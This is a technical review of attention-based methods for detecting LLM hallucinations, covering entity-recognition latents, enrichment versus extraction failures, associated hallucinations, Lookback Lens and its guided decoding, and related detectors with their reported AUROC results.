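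In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" latent is active on "Michael Jordan", and the best "unknown" latent is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The latents don't separate known from unknown entities perfectly. On 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown latent was active 53% of the time and the known latent 6%. Some of those titles may have appeared in the training data, for example as the names of older songs.

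Some attention heads move facts from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 18 promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. This head and a similar one in layer 20 attended much more to known names than to unknown ones.

To test whether the latents affect attention, Ferrando and colleagues added a latent's direction $d$ to the hidden state at the last token of the name:

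$$x_j^{\text{new}} = x_j + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ignoring normalisation and any processing in between, this changes a later head's score for the name by

$$\Delta s_{i,j} = \frac{\alpha \left(x_i W_Q\right)\left(d\, W_K\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

If the score falls by 1 and the other scores stay the same, an attention weight of 0.30 falls to 0.14. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown direction to a known name reduced attention to that name, and adding the known direction to an unknown name increased it.

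They repeated the procedure with 10 random latents, using 100 prompts. The known direction raised average attention significantly more than the random latent did in 10 of 10 tests in both Gemma models, and in 7 of 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown direction lowered it significantly more than the random latent did in 9 of 10 tests in Gemma 2 2B and 10 of 10 in Llama, but in only 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B did so in 9 of 10. These counts measure how reliably the change exceeds that from a random latent, but not the size of the change, which varies by head.

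This supports missing knowledge over weak delivery as the explanation for weak attention, because a marker of recognition at the name changes the attention of later heads. It is less informative about errors, since adding $d$ changes both how much heads attend to the name and the content they move from it. Either change could explain an effect on the answer.

It also doesn't fully separate knowledge from popularity, because known entities are presumably more popular. Ferrando and colleagues tested one simple popularity account, that the latents only track how predictable a token is from the words before it. Across general web text, they found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and token predictability.

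The definition of "known" also allows for strong attention with a wrong answer. A player counts as known if the model gets his team and birthplace right but his birth date wrong. If attention depends on whether the model recognizes the player, it may be strong for all three questions.

### Attention can fall while the fact remains

Missing knowledge can't explain every case of weak attention. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues built a controlled test of this using invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. One of them, Darreus Hsiao, studied dentistry.

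Dang and colleagues first trained a model, usually Qwen2.5-1.5B, on facts about some of these people. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions, using either facts it had already learned or facts about people it had never encountered. They tested it on a third set of people. The model had learned the facts about them in the first stage, but the fine-tuning did not include those facts.

When the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as majors, all concerned new facts, accuracy on the test questions about that attribute fell by more than half. Attention to people's names was also lower than in a model fine-tuned only on facts it had already learned. Errors increased and attention fell further as the share of new facts grew. Adding a small amount of already learned material late in fine-tuning restored attention to the names and removed much of the harm.

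Popularity can't explain this, because the test people were the same each time. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain it either, since the model had learned the test facts and recovered much of its accuracy without seeing them again. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on questions whose answers it can't recall learns to guess from the wording, and so relies less on the name. Dang and colleagues similarly describe the result as over-reliance on the surrounding context.

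This is the best evidence here for weak delivery, but it isn't decisive. Fine-tuning updated every parameter, so attention to the name may have declined alongside some other change that caused the errors. The setting is also artificial, because most fine-tuning data mixes new facts with familiar ones. When Dang and colleagues kept some familiar facts about the affected attribute in the mix, accuracy fell much more slowly as the share of new facts rose.

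Models also make errors on facts they know without any retraining. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that a model can consistently answer correctly until a seemingly trivial change to the prompt produces a confident wrong answer. The stored fact and the subject's popularity are the same in both versions, so comparing attention to the name between them would test weak delivery more cleanly than comparing famous people with obscure ones.

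### Too little knowledge, or the wrong choice

A model can also output a competing fact even though the correct one reached the vector at the name. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) distinguish this failure from missing knowledge in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They tested Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, all with 6 to 7 billion parameters, on about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is".

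For each wrong answer, they took the output of every layer's MLP at the last token of the subject, converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary, and checked where the true answer ranked. If the true answer never reached the top 1% in any layer, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, meaning that the early layers had retrieved too little information about the subject. If it did, they called it an extraction hallucination, meaning that the right answer was available but later attention failed to select it.

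Extraction failures made up 78% of Llama-2's errors and 70% of Pythia's, but only 33% of GPT-J's. These shares may be too high, because a token can pass the test by chance. In a model with 32 layers, a random token would reach the top 1% at least once about 28% of the time if the layers' rankings were independent. Real layers have similar rankings, so the true figure is lower, but the test probably still counts some enrichment failures as extraction failures.

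Yu and colleagues supported the distinction by adding noise to the subject until the model leaned towards the right answer, and then exchanging single layer outputs between the noisy and normal runs. Lower-layer MLPs at the subject had the most influence on enrichment failures. Upper-layer attention at the end of the prompt had the most influence on extraction failures. (Their cut-off for a successful noisy run was a log ratio below 1 between the wrong and right answers, which strictly allows the wrong answer to remain up to 2.7 times as likely.)

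They measured the output of the attention layers but not the weights on the subject's tokens, so we have to infer those weights from the mechanism. After an enrichment failure, the vector at the subject contains little for later heads to match, so attention to it should be weak. SAT Probe can catch this kind of error.

In an extraction failure, the vector at the subject is rich in facts, but attention to it could be weak or strong. Heads might extract too little from the subject, or extract plenty but pass on the wrong fact. Yu and colleagues found that attention outputs fail to favour the right answer in both types of error, which is consistent with either weak or strong attention to the subject.

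Another measurement suggests that attention heads often move the wrong fact. Yu and colleagues estimated how strongly a subject is associated with an answer by multiplying their input vectors. In extraction failures, the association averaged 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. In enrichment failures, both were weaker, at 0.81 for the wrong answer and 0.47 for the right one. A head that draws heavily on a subject with a strong but wrong association will pass on the wrong answer.

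Confidence doesn't clearly separate enrichment failures from extraction failures. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain in enrichment failures, but their table shows slightly higher entropy, meaning less certainty, for extraction failures (4.76 against 4.54).

### Wrong answers built on real associations

The most direct challenge to attention-based detection is *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026). Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may answer "Chicago" because the training data often mentions Obama and Chicago together, although he was born in Honolulu. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her may answer "Portland", an answer that depends little on the subject.

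Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination and the Portland answer an unassociated one. To sort errors into these groups, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

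$P$ is the distribution with attention intact, $Q$ the distribution with it blocked, and $M$ their average. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The table compares the groups, and its AUROC rows show how well each measure separates each type of error from correct answers. Every row except the second concerns LLaMA-3-8B.

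| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Answers from Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |
| Length of the subject's vector in middle layers, relative to correct answers | 1 | about 1 | about 0.95 |
| Attention contribution from the subject, middle layers | large | large | smaller |
| Similarity of last-token hidden states within the group, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
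| AUROC of a probe on attention to the subject | – | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of answer probability | – | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| AUROC of Wikipedia page views | – | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The attention probe works much like SAT Probe, and it was hardly better than chance on associated errors. In Mistral it also scored 0.58 on these errors, compared with 0.87 on unassociated errors. Probes on hidden states also did far worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones, though in LLaMA they did slightly better than the attention probe. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal signals mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the result is true.

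Part of this contrast follows from the labels. Associated errors are defined as those where blocking attention to the subject has a large effect, so strong attention in that group is unsurprising. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that corrupting the hidden states of the subject or of the last token also affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and they didn't use those interventions to assign the labels. This supports the contrast, although an answer that relies heavily on attention to the subject will also depend on the subject's hidden state.

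The cut-off also makes the groups sound more distinct than they may be. An error counts as unassociated if it relies on the subject even slightly less than the average correct answer does, although the subject may still matter a lot. A continuous measure of reliance would show whether there are two kinds of error or a gradual range. Still, the labels can't have created the errors themselves, and 16% of LLaMA's errors relied on the subject more than the average correct answer did.

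### What associated errors do to a weak-attention detector

If a detector scores associated errors like correct answers, no cut-off can separate the two. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly.

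If a detector based on weak attention flagged LLaMA's 12,293 answers at the same rates, about 4,800 would remain unflagged. Among these, the error rate would be 49%, down from 71% for all answers, and the associated share of errors would be 43%, up from 16%. Even if the detector caught every unassociated error, associated errors would still make up about 29% of the remaining answers (1,406 out of 4,912).

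That limit depends on the questions. Among the fifth of birth-year answers that SAT Probe ranked highest for the largest Llama-2 model, only 6% were wrong, so associated errors must be rarer there. This may be because a player's name is rarely tied to a particular wrong year, whereas a politician's name can be strongly tied to several cities.

The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of error types. AUROC is a probability over pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so for a fixed score the overall value is the average of the values for each error type, weighted by their shares of the errors. Using the table's two values for attention, the overall AUROC would be 0.87 if 16% of the errors were associated and 0.75 if half were. Both figures are probably too high, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type, and training on a mixture lowered performance on unassociated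 errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

A simple rule that flags weak reliance on the subject could do worse than chance on associated errors, because they all show more reliance than the average correct answer. A trained probe can partly avoid this problem by using particular heads, but the result of 0.58 suggests that the heads carry little useful signal. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for the two types of error and checking facts against an outside source, not just internal signals.

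In the table, page views alone scored 0.87 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Mistral on unassociated errors, only 0.05 and 0.03 below attention. Most of what attention detects in those errors could therefore come from the subject's popularity. SAT Probe consistently beat popularity on Llama-2, which suggests that some of the signal has another source, but neither comparison holds popularity fixed. Calculating AUROC separately within narrow bands of page views could do that.

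*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* describes a pattern consistent with both the knowledge and popularity explanations. Internal signals of correctness that depend on information flowing from the question to the answer tend to accompany popular entities and more accurate answers, while signals that come from the generated answer itself are more common for obscure facts. This is more optimistic than the conclusion of Cheang and colleagues, because it implies that a second signal exists where recall from the question is weak. But a detector that measures attention at the last prompt token can't use a signal that appears only after the model has written its answer.

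### Does raising attention correct answers?

To test directly whether weak attention to a name causes wrong answers, one can raise that attention and count how many wrong answers become right. Research on attention steering comes close to this test but mostly measures something else. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, a method that lets a user mark part of a prompt and then shifts the model's attention towards it without changing the model's parameters. In tests with LLaMA-7B on four tasks, PASTA improved accuracy by an average of 22% over prompting with examples.

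PASTA's tasks involved complex instructions, long texts, and conflicts between a supplied text and what the model had learned. The marked text always contained the information needed, so a model could improve just by using it more. But in a closed-book question, the marked text would be a name, and the answer would have to come from the model's parameters. A 22% gain on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that emphasising "Michael Jordan" would produce the right birth year.

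Ferrando and colleagues provide indirect evidence from closed-book questions. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the known direction to unknown names slightly reduced refusals. When asked about a nonexistent basketball player, Wilson Brown, the unmodified model refused to answer, but the steered model invented an answer. This experiment used a steering strength of 400 to 550, compared with 100 in the attention tests, and measured refusals instead of accuracy. Still, the same direction that raises attention to an unknown name can turn a refusal into a false answer, as one would expect if the fact is missing.

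Yu and colleagues report improving factual accuracy by fine-tuning models to raise the right answer in MLP outputs, and to raise it above the wrong answer in attention outputs. They tested the models on paraphrases of questions the original models had answered wrongly. On Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, Llama-2 got 47.6% of these right, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. For GPT-J, the figures were 43.8% and 34.4%. Changing the outputs of MLPs and attention layers can therefore improve accuracy, but the training used the correct answers and changed both components together. It didn't test the effect of a larger attention weight on the name.

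Attention can differ consistently between right and wrong answers without being a useful place to intervene. On Nguyen and Salim's belief questions, attention to the claim differed in this way in all ten models, but suppressing it changed accuracy by at most 1% in seven of them.

A closed-book version of this test would be simple to run. Adding a constant $b$ to a head's scores for the name before the softmax multiplies the odds of attending to it by $e^b$, so with $b = 1$ a weight of 0.05 becomes about 0.13. This leaves the content at the name unchanged in the layer where it is applied, unlike adding a direction to the hidden state. As a control, the experimenter would need to give other words in the question the same boost, and would also need to count both the wrong answers the change corrects and the right answers it spoils.

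An experiment that boosts attention to the name should first split the wrong answers using the ranking test of Yu and colleagues. If errors are often caused by attention carrying too little information from the name, the boost should correct many errors where the right answer is already present at the name, and few where it isn't. Associated errors should be checked separately, because if a model already draws "Chicago" from Obama's name, the boost may only make that answer more likely.

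## Detecting an answer that ignores the supplied text

SAT Probe measures attention to a name or condition in the request, but a request to summarise an article doesn't contain one. An unsupported statement in the summary could concern any person, date or sum of money in the article. Chuang and colleagues therefore measured attention to the whole supplied text and compared it with attention to the words the model had already written. They tested the resulting detector, Lookback Lens, on Llama-2 chat models in 2024, so its scores are out of date. Researchers still use the method as a baseline for newer detectors.

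### The ratio and the classifier

At step $t$, the model has a prompt of $N$ tokens and has written $t-1$ tokens of its answer. For each head, Lookback Lens averages the attention weights over the two groups separately and then compares the averages:

$$\bar{A}_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j, \qquad LR = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}+\bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

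Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the head gives to token $i$ at that step. The lookback ratio $LR$ is close to 1 when the average context token gets far more weight than the average generated token, and close to 0 when it gets far less. If a head gives every token the same weight, the ratio is 0.5, however long the prompt and the answer are.

The formula counts the whole input as context, including instructions such as "summarise this article". The first token of the answer has no ratio, so the developer has to skip that token or assign it a value.

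In the 7-billion-parameter model, each step gives a vector of 1,024 ratios, one per head. Chuang and colleagues averaged these vectors over a span of text and passed the average to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the context supports the span. They used scikit-learn's default L2 penalty, which shrinks the heads' coefficients but, unlike SAT Probe's L1 penalty, doesn't set them to zero.

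For example, suppose a model has two heads, and training gives them coefficients of 6 and −2, with a constant of −0.3. Over a three-token phrase, the first head's ratios are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, and the second head's are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.75. The averages are 0.15 and 0.70, so the total is 0.9 − 1.4 − 0.3 = −0.8, and the probability that the text supports the phrase is 0.31. Another phrase, with averages of 0.45 and 0.50, gets a total of 1.4 and a probability of 0.80.

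### Why the ratio rises as an answer gets longer

Suppose an attention head gives 0.6 of its weight to 100 context tokens and 0.4 to 10 generated tokens. The average weight per token is 0.006 for the context and 0.04 for the generated text, so the ratio of the context average to the sum of the two averages is 0.006/0.046, or about 0.13. Thirty tokens later, the head still splits its weight 0.6 to 0.4, but the 0.4 now covers 40 generated tokens. Their average falls to 0.01, and the ratio rises to 0.006/0.016, or 0.375.

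The ratio has almost tripled, though the head relies on the context as much as before. If the classifier's coefficient for this head is 8, the change adds almost 2 to the total and makes the odds that the span is supported about 7 times as high.

A little algebra separates the two influences. If $c$ is the share of a head's attention that goes to the context and $m$ is the number of generated tokens, then

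$$\log\frac{LR}{1-LR} = \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \log\frac{m}{N}$$

The first term on the right depends only on how the head divides its attention, and the second depends only on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. If the division of attention stays the same, doubling the length of the answer doubles the odds $LR/(1-LR)$, and doubling the length of the prompt halves them. The head in the example would have a ratio of only 0.015 if the prompt had 1,000 tokens and the answer had 10.

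How much this matters in practice depends on the head. A head with uniform attention gives the context a smaller share as the answer grows, and the two terms cancel out. If a head always gives 0.4 of its weight to the last few words, its ratio will drift upwards as in the example. Chuang and colleagues don't report how the ratio changes over the course of an answer.

Drift is a problem if errors also depend on position. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites two studies that found more factual errors in later parts of long texts, and another in which longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. If errors cluster late, a classifier can infer position from a drifting head and predict errors from position alone. To prevent this, a developer can use $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ as the input instead of the ratio, or at least train a second classifier on $m$ and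 $N$ alone to see how well length predicts the labels.

The ratio also doesn't reflect how the weight is distributed within each group. If a head assigns a weight of 0.6 to the prompt, the ratio is the same whether that weight is on the sentence with the relevant date or on an unrelated paragraph. It is also the same whether the other 0.4 is on one generated token or spread evenly over forty.

This second case can occur with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from many later tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) links sinks among the generated tokens to hallucinations, and argues that lookback detectors mainly respond to attention collapsing onto the generated text. A low ratio may therefore reflect one dominant token in the answer more than a general neglect of the source. (The paper describes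 such sinks as raising the lookback ratio. In the formula above they lower it, so check the direction before reusing someone else's code.)

### Labels from the model's own answers

To train the detector, Chuang and colleagues needed supported and unsupported statements from the same model. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with a document containing the answer, placed between two irrelevant documents. The model always chose its most probable next token, and answers could have up to 256 tokens.

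GPT-4o then checked each response against the source and listed the exact phrases that the source didn't support. Its input also included a reference summary or a list of accepted answers. This cost about $12 for the summaries and $16 for the questions, so a developer can afford to repeat the labelling for a new model.

Three annotators each reviewed GPT-4o's judgments of 70 summaries, and a majority agreed with 68 of them. For questions, a majority agreed with 47 of 50. Agreement was high, but with such small samples the true error rates could be as high as about 10% for summaries and 16% for questions. The 70 summaries came from XSum, a news dataset that Chuang and colleagues later used to test guided decoding, while the detector was trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries. Annotators saw GPT-4o's judgment before giving their own, which may have encouraged agreement. They judged only whether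 it was correct, and the reported rates don't measure how accurately GPT-4o marked the start and end of each unsupported phrase.

Chuang and colleagues rejected ready-made datasets such as HaluEval, which pairs human-annotated correct responses with false ones that GPT-3.5 wrote on request, because a classifier could learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of whether the source supports it. They also argued that attention weights are more meaningful when the model generates the text itself than when it processes text written by someone else.

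Later results support the first objection. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on HaluEval and on datasets with naturally occurring errors. It measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught. Every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, and one reached 0.996, but all scored below 0.7 on natural errors. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in HaluBench, a collection that includes HaluEval. They reported that a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 using only word frequencies in the answers, without the source texts. They filtered the data before testing their own detectors.

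The evidence on the second objection is mixed. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, retrained Lookback Lens on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses from six models with errors marked by hand. They fed the responses to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had written none of them. With eight-token windows, Lookback Lens had an F1 of 0.205 on question answering, 0.006 on descriptions of structured data and 0 on summaries.

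Those poor results may be due more to the cut-off than to the ratio. Ogasa and Arase found that the classifier predicted "no hallucination" almost everywhere because unsupported tokens are rare. A logistic regression trained on such data may rarely give an error probability above 0.5, even if it ranks errors well. Their paper doesn't report an AUROC for Lookback Lens, which would show whether the ranking was useful. Choosing the cut-off on validation data is a simple precaution.

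Volodichev and colleagues did measure the ranking. They used Qwen3-8B to read existing answers from the six sources in HaluBench, and simplified Lookback Lens by averaging the ratios of at most ten heads. When they chose and tested heads on the same source, AUROC was 0.88 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluEval, so attention recorded while reading an answer can predict hallucination well. On the other four sources, AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.65. When they chose heads on one source and tested them on the others, the average was 0.51, no better than chance.

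This simplified version has no learned coefficients, so it doesn't show how well the full classifier would perform. But some of the weak results are probably inherent to the measure. The AUROC was 0.58 on DROP, where questions often require arithmetic on numbers in a passage, and a model can attend closely to the right numbers and still add them up wrongly.

### How well it found unsupported statements

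Chuang and colleagues tested the classifier on the phrases GPT-4o had marked and on windows of eight tokens. A window counted as unsupported if it overlapped a marked phrase. They compared the classifier with two text-entailment models of 86 million parameters each. These models read the source and a statement and judge whether the source supports the statement, without using Llama's internals. One was a public model trained on roughly 731,000 examples. Chuang and colleagues trained the other on the same data as Lookback Lens.

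| Detector | Training task | Test task | AUROC, marked spans | AUROC, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lookback Lens | Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Public entailment model | Other data | Summaries | 0.77 | 0.57 |
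| Public entailment model | Other data | Questions | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Entailment model, same data | Questions | Summaries | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Entailment model, same data | Summaries | Questions | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The scores for marked spans are impressive, especially across tasks, but the problem is easier than the one a deployed detector faces because someone has already found where each possible error begins and ends.

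The way Chuang and colleagues chose the supported spans may also have helped the classifier. Each supported span was either a whole correct response or the text before the first error or after the last one. The unsupported spans were phrases GPT-4o had listed when asked for exact phrases or named entities. So the classifier often had to separate short names and figures from long stretches of ordinary prose. Some heads probably behave differently when the model writes a number than when it writes "the", whether or not the number is right. Comparing wrong names and figures with correct ones would remove this advantage.

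Windows of equal length are a fairer test, and a detector would also use them while the model writes. Across tasks, AUROC fell to 0.66, above chance but too weak for a detector that blocks text on its own. On questions, the entailment model trained on the same data scored 0.65, so the lead over text-based checking nearly disappeared there.

The within-task window scores of 0.85 and 0.87 also need some caution. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so their average ratios are nearly identical. Chuang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over two-fold validation, in which each half of the data serves once as the test set. If the split put windows from one response in both halves, the classifier would have trained on near-copies of its test examples. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data by source document.

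The entailment models were also at a disadvantage because a fragment of eight tokens often isn't a complete statement. Entailment models have since improved considerably. Volodichev and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter entailment checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on whole answers. Its AUROC was 0.88 on RAGTruth questions, 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.75 on TRIVIA+, another benchmark of answers to questions about supplied documents. They also simply asked a general model, Qwen3.5-9B, whether each answer was supported, and it scored 0.91, 0.86 and 0.79. Checkers like these are now a better baseline for lookback detectors than the small models of 2024.

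### Which heads and layers carry the signal

Chuang and colleagues ranked the heads by the size of their coefficients and retrained the classifier on the highest-ranked ones to see how many it needs. They tested this across tasks with marked spans.

| Heads used | Questions → summaries | Summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Top 50 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Top 100 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
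| All 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 100 most positive | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 100 most negative | 0.74 | 0.73 |

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) lists the need for every head in every layer as a weakness of the method, but only the best scores require them all. Using 100 heads, about a tenth of the total, lowers the scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. A developer has to record every head once to find the useful 100, and can ignore the rest afterwards.

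The signal was strongest in the middle of the network. Layers 13 to 16 alone scored 0.81 and 0.78 in the two directions, and layers 17 to 20 did about as well. The first four layers scored 0.70 and 0.64, and the last four 0.66 and 0.71. No group of four layers matched the full set.

Surprisingly, some heads have negative coefficients, which means that more attention from them to the context lowers the predicted probability that a statement is supported. In one example, the model added an unsupported phrase, "and in Germany in the 14th century". During that phrase, the ratios of the top positive heads fell, while those of the top negative heads rose slightly. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads ground the answer in the context, and that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself and so should attend to what the model has already written.

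A negative coefficient doesn't prove that a head attends more to the context when the model makes an error. In a regression with many correlated inputs, one input can get a negative coefficient because it cancels out something that another input also contains. Here, that shared component could be length, because every head's log-odds contain the same term, $\log(m/N)$, and subtracting one head's log-odds from another's removes it. The classifier uses the ratios instead of the log-odds, so subtraction would cancel the effect of length only approximately, but this could still give a negative coefficient to a head that has nothing to do with consistency. Measuring each head's AUROC separately, at similar positions in the answer, would show which heads attend more to the context during errors.

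Whatever the reason some heads have positive coefficients and others negative, a detector should not simply add up attention to the source and treat more as better. Using only positive heads or only negative heads worked less well than using the same number of heads chosen by the size of their coefficients, regardless of sign.

The useful heads also differ from model to model. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. They calculated every head's lookback ratio for the same hallucinated token in both models. When they matched the heads by layer and number, the correlation between the ratios was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for example, had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. This is expected because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a developer can't copy head numbers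 from a paper on another model. Chuang and colleagues had to fit a mapping between the heads of the 7B and 13B models before they could reuse their detector.

### Recording the weights for long texts

Storing attention weights takes much more memory as texts grow, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. For a layer with 32 heads, Volodichev and colleagues put the full table of weights at about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens, and at tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 14% to 22% of the responses in TRIVIA+ were too long for the attention-based detection it tested.

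The lookback ratio doesn't require the full table. A head's weights add up to 1, so its share of attention to the context, $c$, determines the rest:

$$LR = \frac{c\,m}{c\,m + (1-c)\,N}$$

A program therefore needs to keep only one number per head for each generated token. Volodichev and colleagues compute it by modifying FlashAttention, a widely used algorithm that processes attention in small blocks without storing the whole table of attention weights. Their version keeps a running sum of the weight on the prompt as it processes each block. With Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 processor, collecting this sum and the statistics for four other detectors added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

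Their code handles only complete answers. It can check an answer before a user sees it, or check text from a closed model, but it can't yet supply ratios token by token while a model generates text.

### Choosing among candidate continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to prevent unsupported statements, in a method they call Lookback Lens Guided Decoding. The model samples eight possible continuations of eight tokens each. The detector uses the average ratios of each continuation to estimate the probability that it is supported, and the program keeps the one with the highest probability. This repeats until the answer is complete.

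The method has to work with chunks because the model computes its attention before it picks the next token. At a single step, all candidate tokens share the same attention weights, so the detector can't distinguish between them. It can distinguish between candidate chunks because their different words lead to different attention weights over several steps.

They trained the detector only on the CNN/DailyMail summaries and tested it on other data. On 1,000 XSum articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% with ordinary decoding to 58.6%. On Natural Questions, the share of answers that contained an accepted answer rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. (Chuang and colleagues describe the XSum gain as 9.6%, but it is 9.6 percentage points. The number of incorrect summaries fell by about 19%.)

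The XSum gain is too large to be chance, and sampling alone doesn't seem to explain it, since the same procedure with hidden-state classifiers left the result at about 48%. The gain on Natural Questions is less clearly due to attention, because every classifier tested there improved on ordinary decoding, with scores between 72.5% and 74.2%. Picking one of the eight candidates at random as a control would show how much of that gain comes from sampling.

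The XSum judgments measured only whether the article supported the summary. Selecting for attention to the source could lead the model to copy more of it, and a copied sentence counts as supported even if it makes a poor summary. There is some evidence that overall quality did not suffer. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores for overall quality, the average score was 5.10 out of 10 both with and without guided decoding.

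As a guide, the public entailment model did about as well as Lookback Lens, scoring 59.0% on XSum and 74.2% on Natural Questions. With chunks of 16 tokens, it reached 62.1% on XSum, against 57.7% for Lookback Lens. Longer chunks give an entailment model more complete statements to judge. Lookback Lens had the advantage of needing only about 1,000 labelled summaries from the model itself, while the public model's developers had used hundreds of thousands of examples.

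Guided decoding generates 64 tokens for every eight it keeps. The model can generate the candidates in parallel, but the 7B model still took 20 to 30 seconds per response on the graphics cards Chuang and colleagues used. The extra candidates also don't help if they all contain errors. If each of eight independent candidates has a 10% chance of being free of errors, there is only a 57% chance that at least one is.

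Chuang and colleagues suggested that changing attention directly might be faster. *COMPASS* (2025) does this with a feedback controller that estimates how much the model relies on the context and adjusts individual attention heads at each token. It generates only one version of the answer, and the paper describes the results as competitive with guided decoding. But such steering can change the lookback ratio directly, so a higher ratio afterwards is not evidence that the answer is better supported. Checking whether it is requires examining the text itself.

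## Choosing another attention measure, or moving a detector to a new model

A developer could change several design choices in Lookback Lens. It counts the whole prompt as context, uses every head, reduces each head's attention to a ratio, and uses attention weights instead of contributions. Its coefficients are also fitted to one model, so a developer who switches models has to retrain the detector or find a way to transfer it. Later detectors differ from Lookback Lens in some of these choices, but they tend to differ in several at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

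### Counting only the supplied passage

Lookback Lens counts attention to the whole prompt, including instructions and any system prompt. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, object that this could make the detector less robust when the prompt changes. For example, a head that attended strongly to the instructions would seem to rely on the context even if it ignored the supplied passage. *AggTruth* uses only the attention weights on that passage.

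They tried four ways of reducing a head's weights on the passage to one number. If $a_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to passage token $i$ at one step, $C$ the number of passage tokens and $H$ the number of heads in the layer, the first three are

$$\text{Sum}_h = \sum_{i=1}^{C} a_{h,i}, \qquad \text{Entropy}_h = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} a_{h,i}\log_2 a_{h,i}, \qquad \text{CosSim}_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h' \ne h}\frac{a_h \cdot a_{h'}}{\lVert a_h\rVert\,\lVert a_{h'}\rVert}$$

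The sum is the share of the head's attention that goes to the passage. Entropy is higher when that attention is spread over many tokens. CosSim measures how closely a head's weights resemble those of the other heads in its layer. The fourth measure, JS-Div, is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a head's weights and the average weights of its layer. For entropy and JS-Div, Matys and colleagues add one extra entry for attention that goes outside the passage, so that the weights add up to 1. (Their printed formulas sum over passage tokens only, so anyone reimplementing the method has to decide whether to include the extra entry.)

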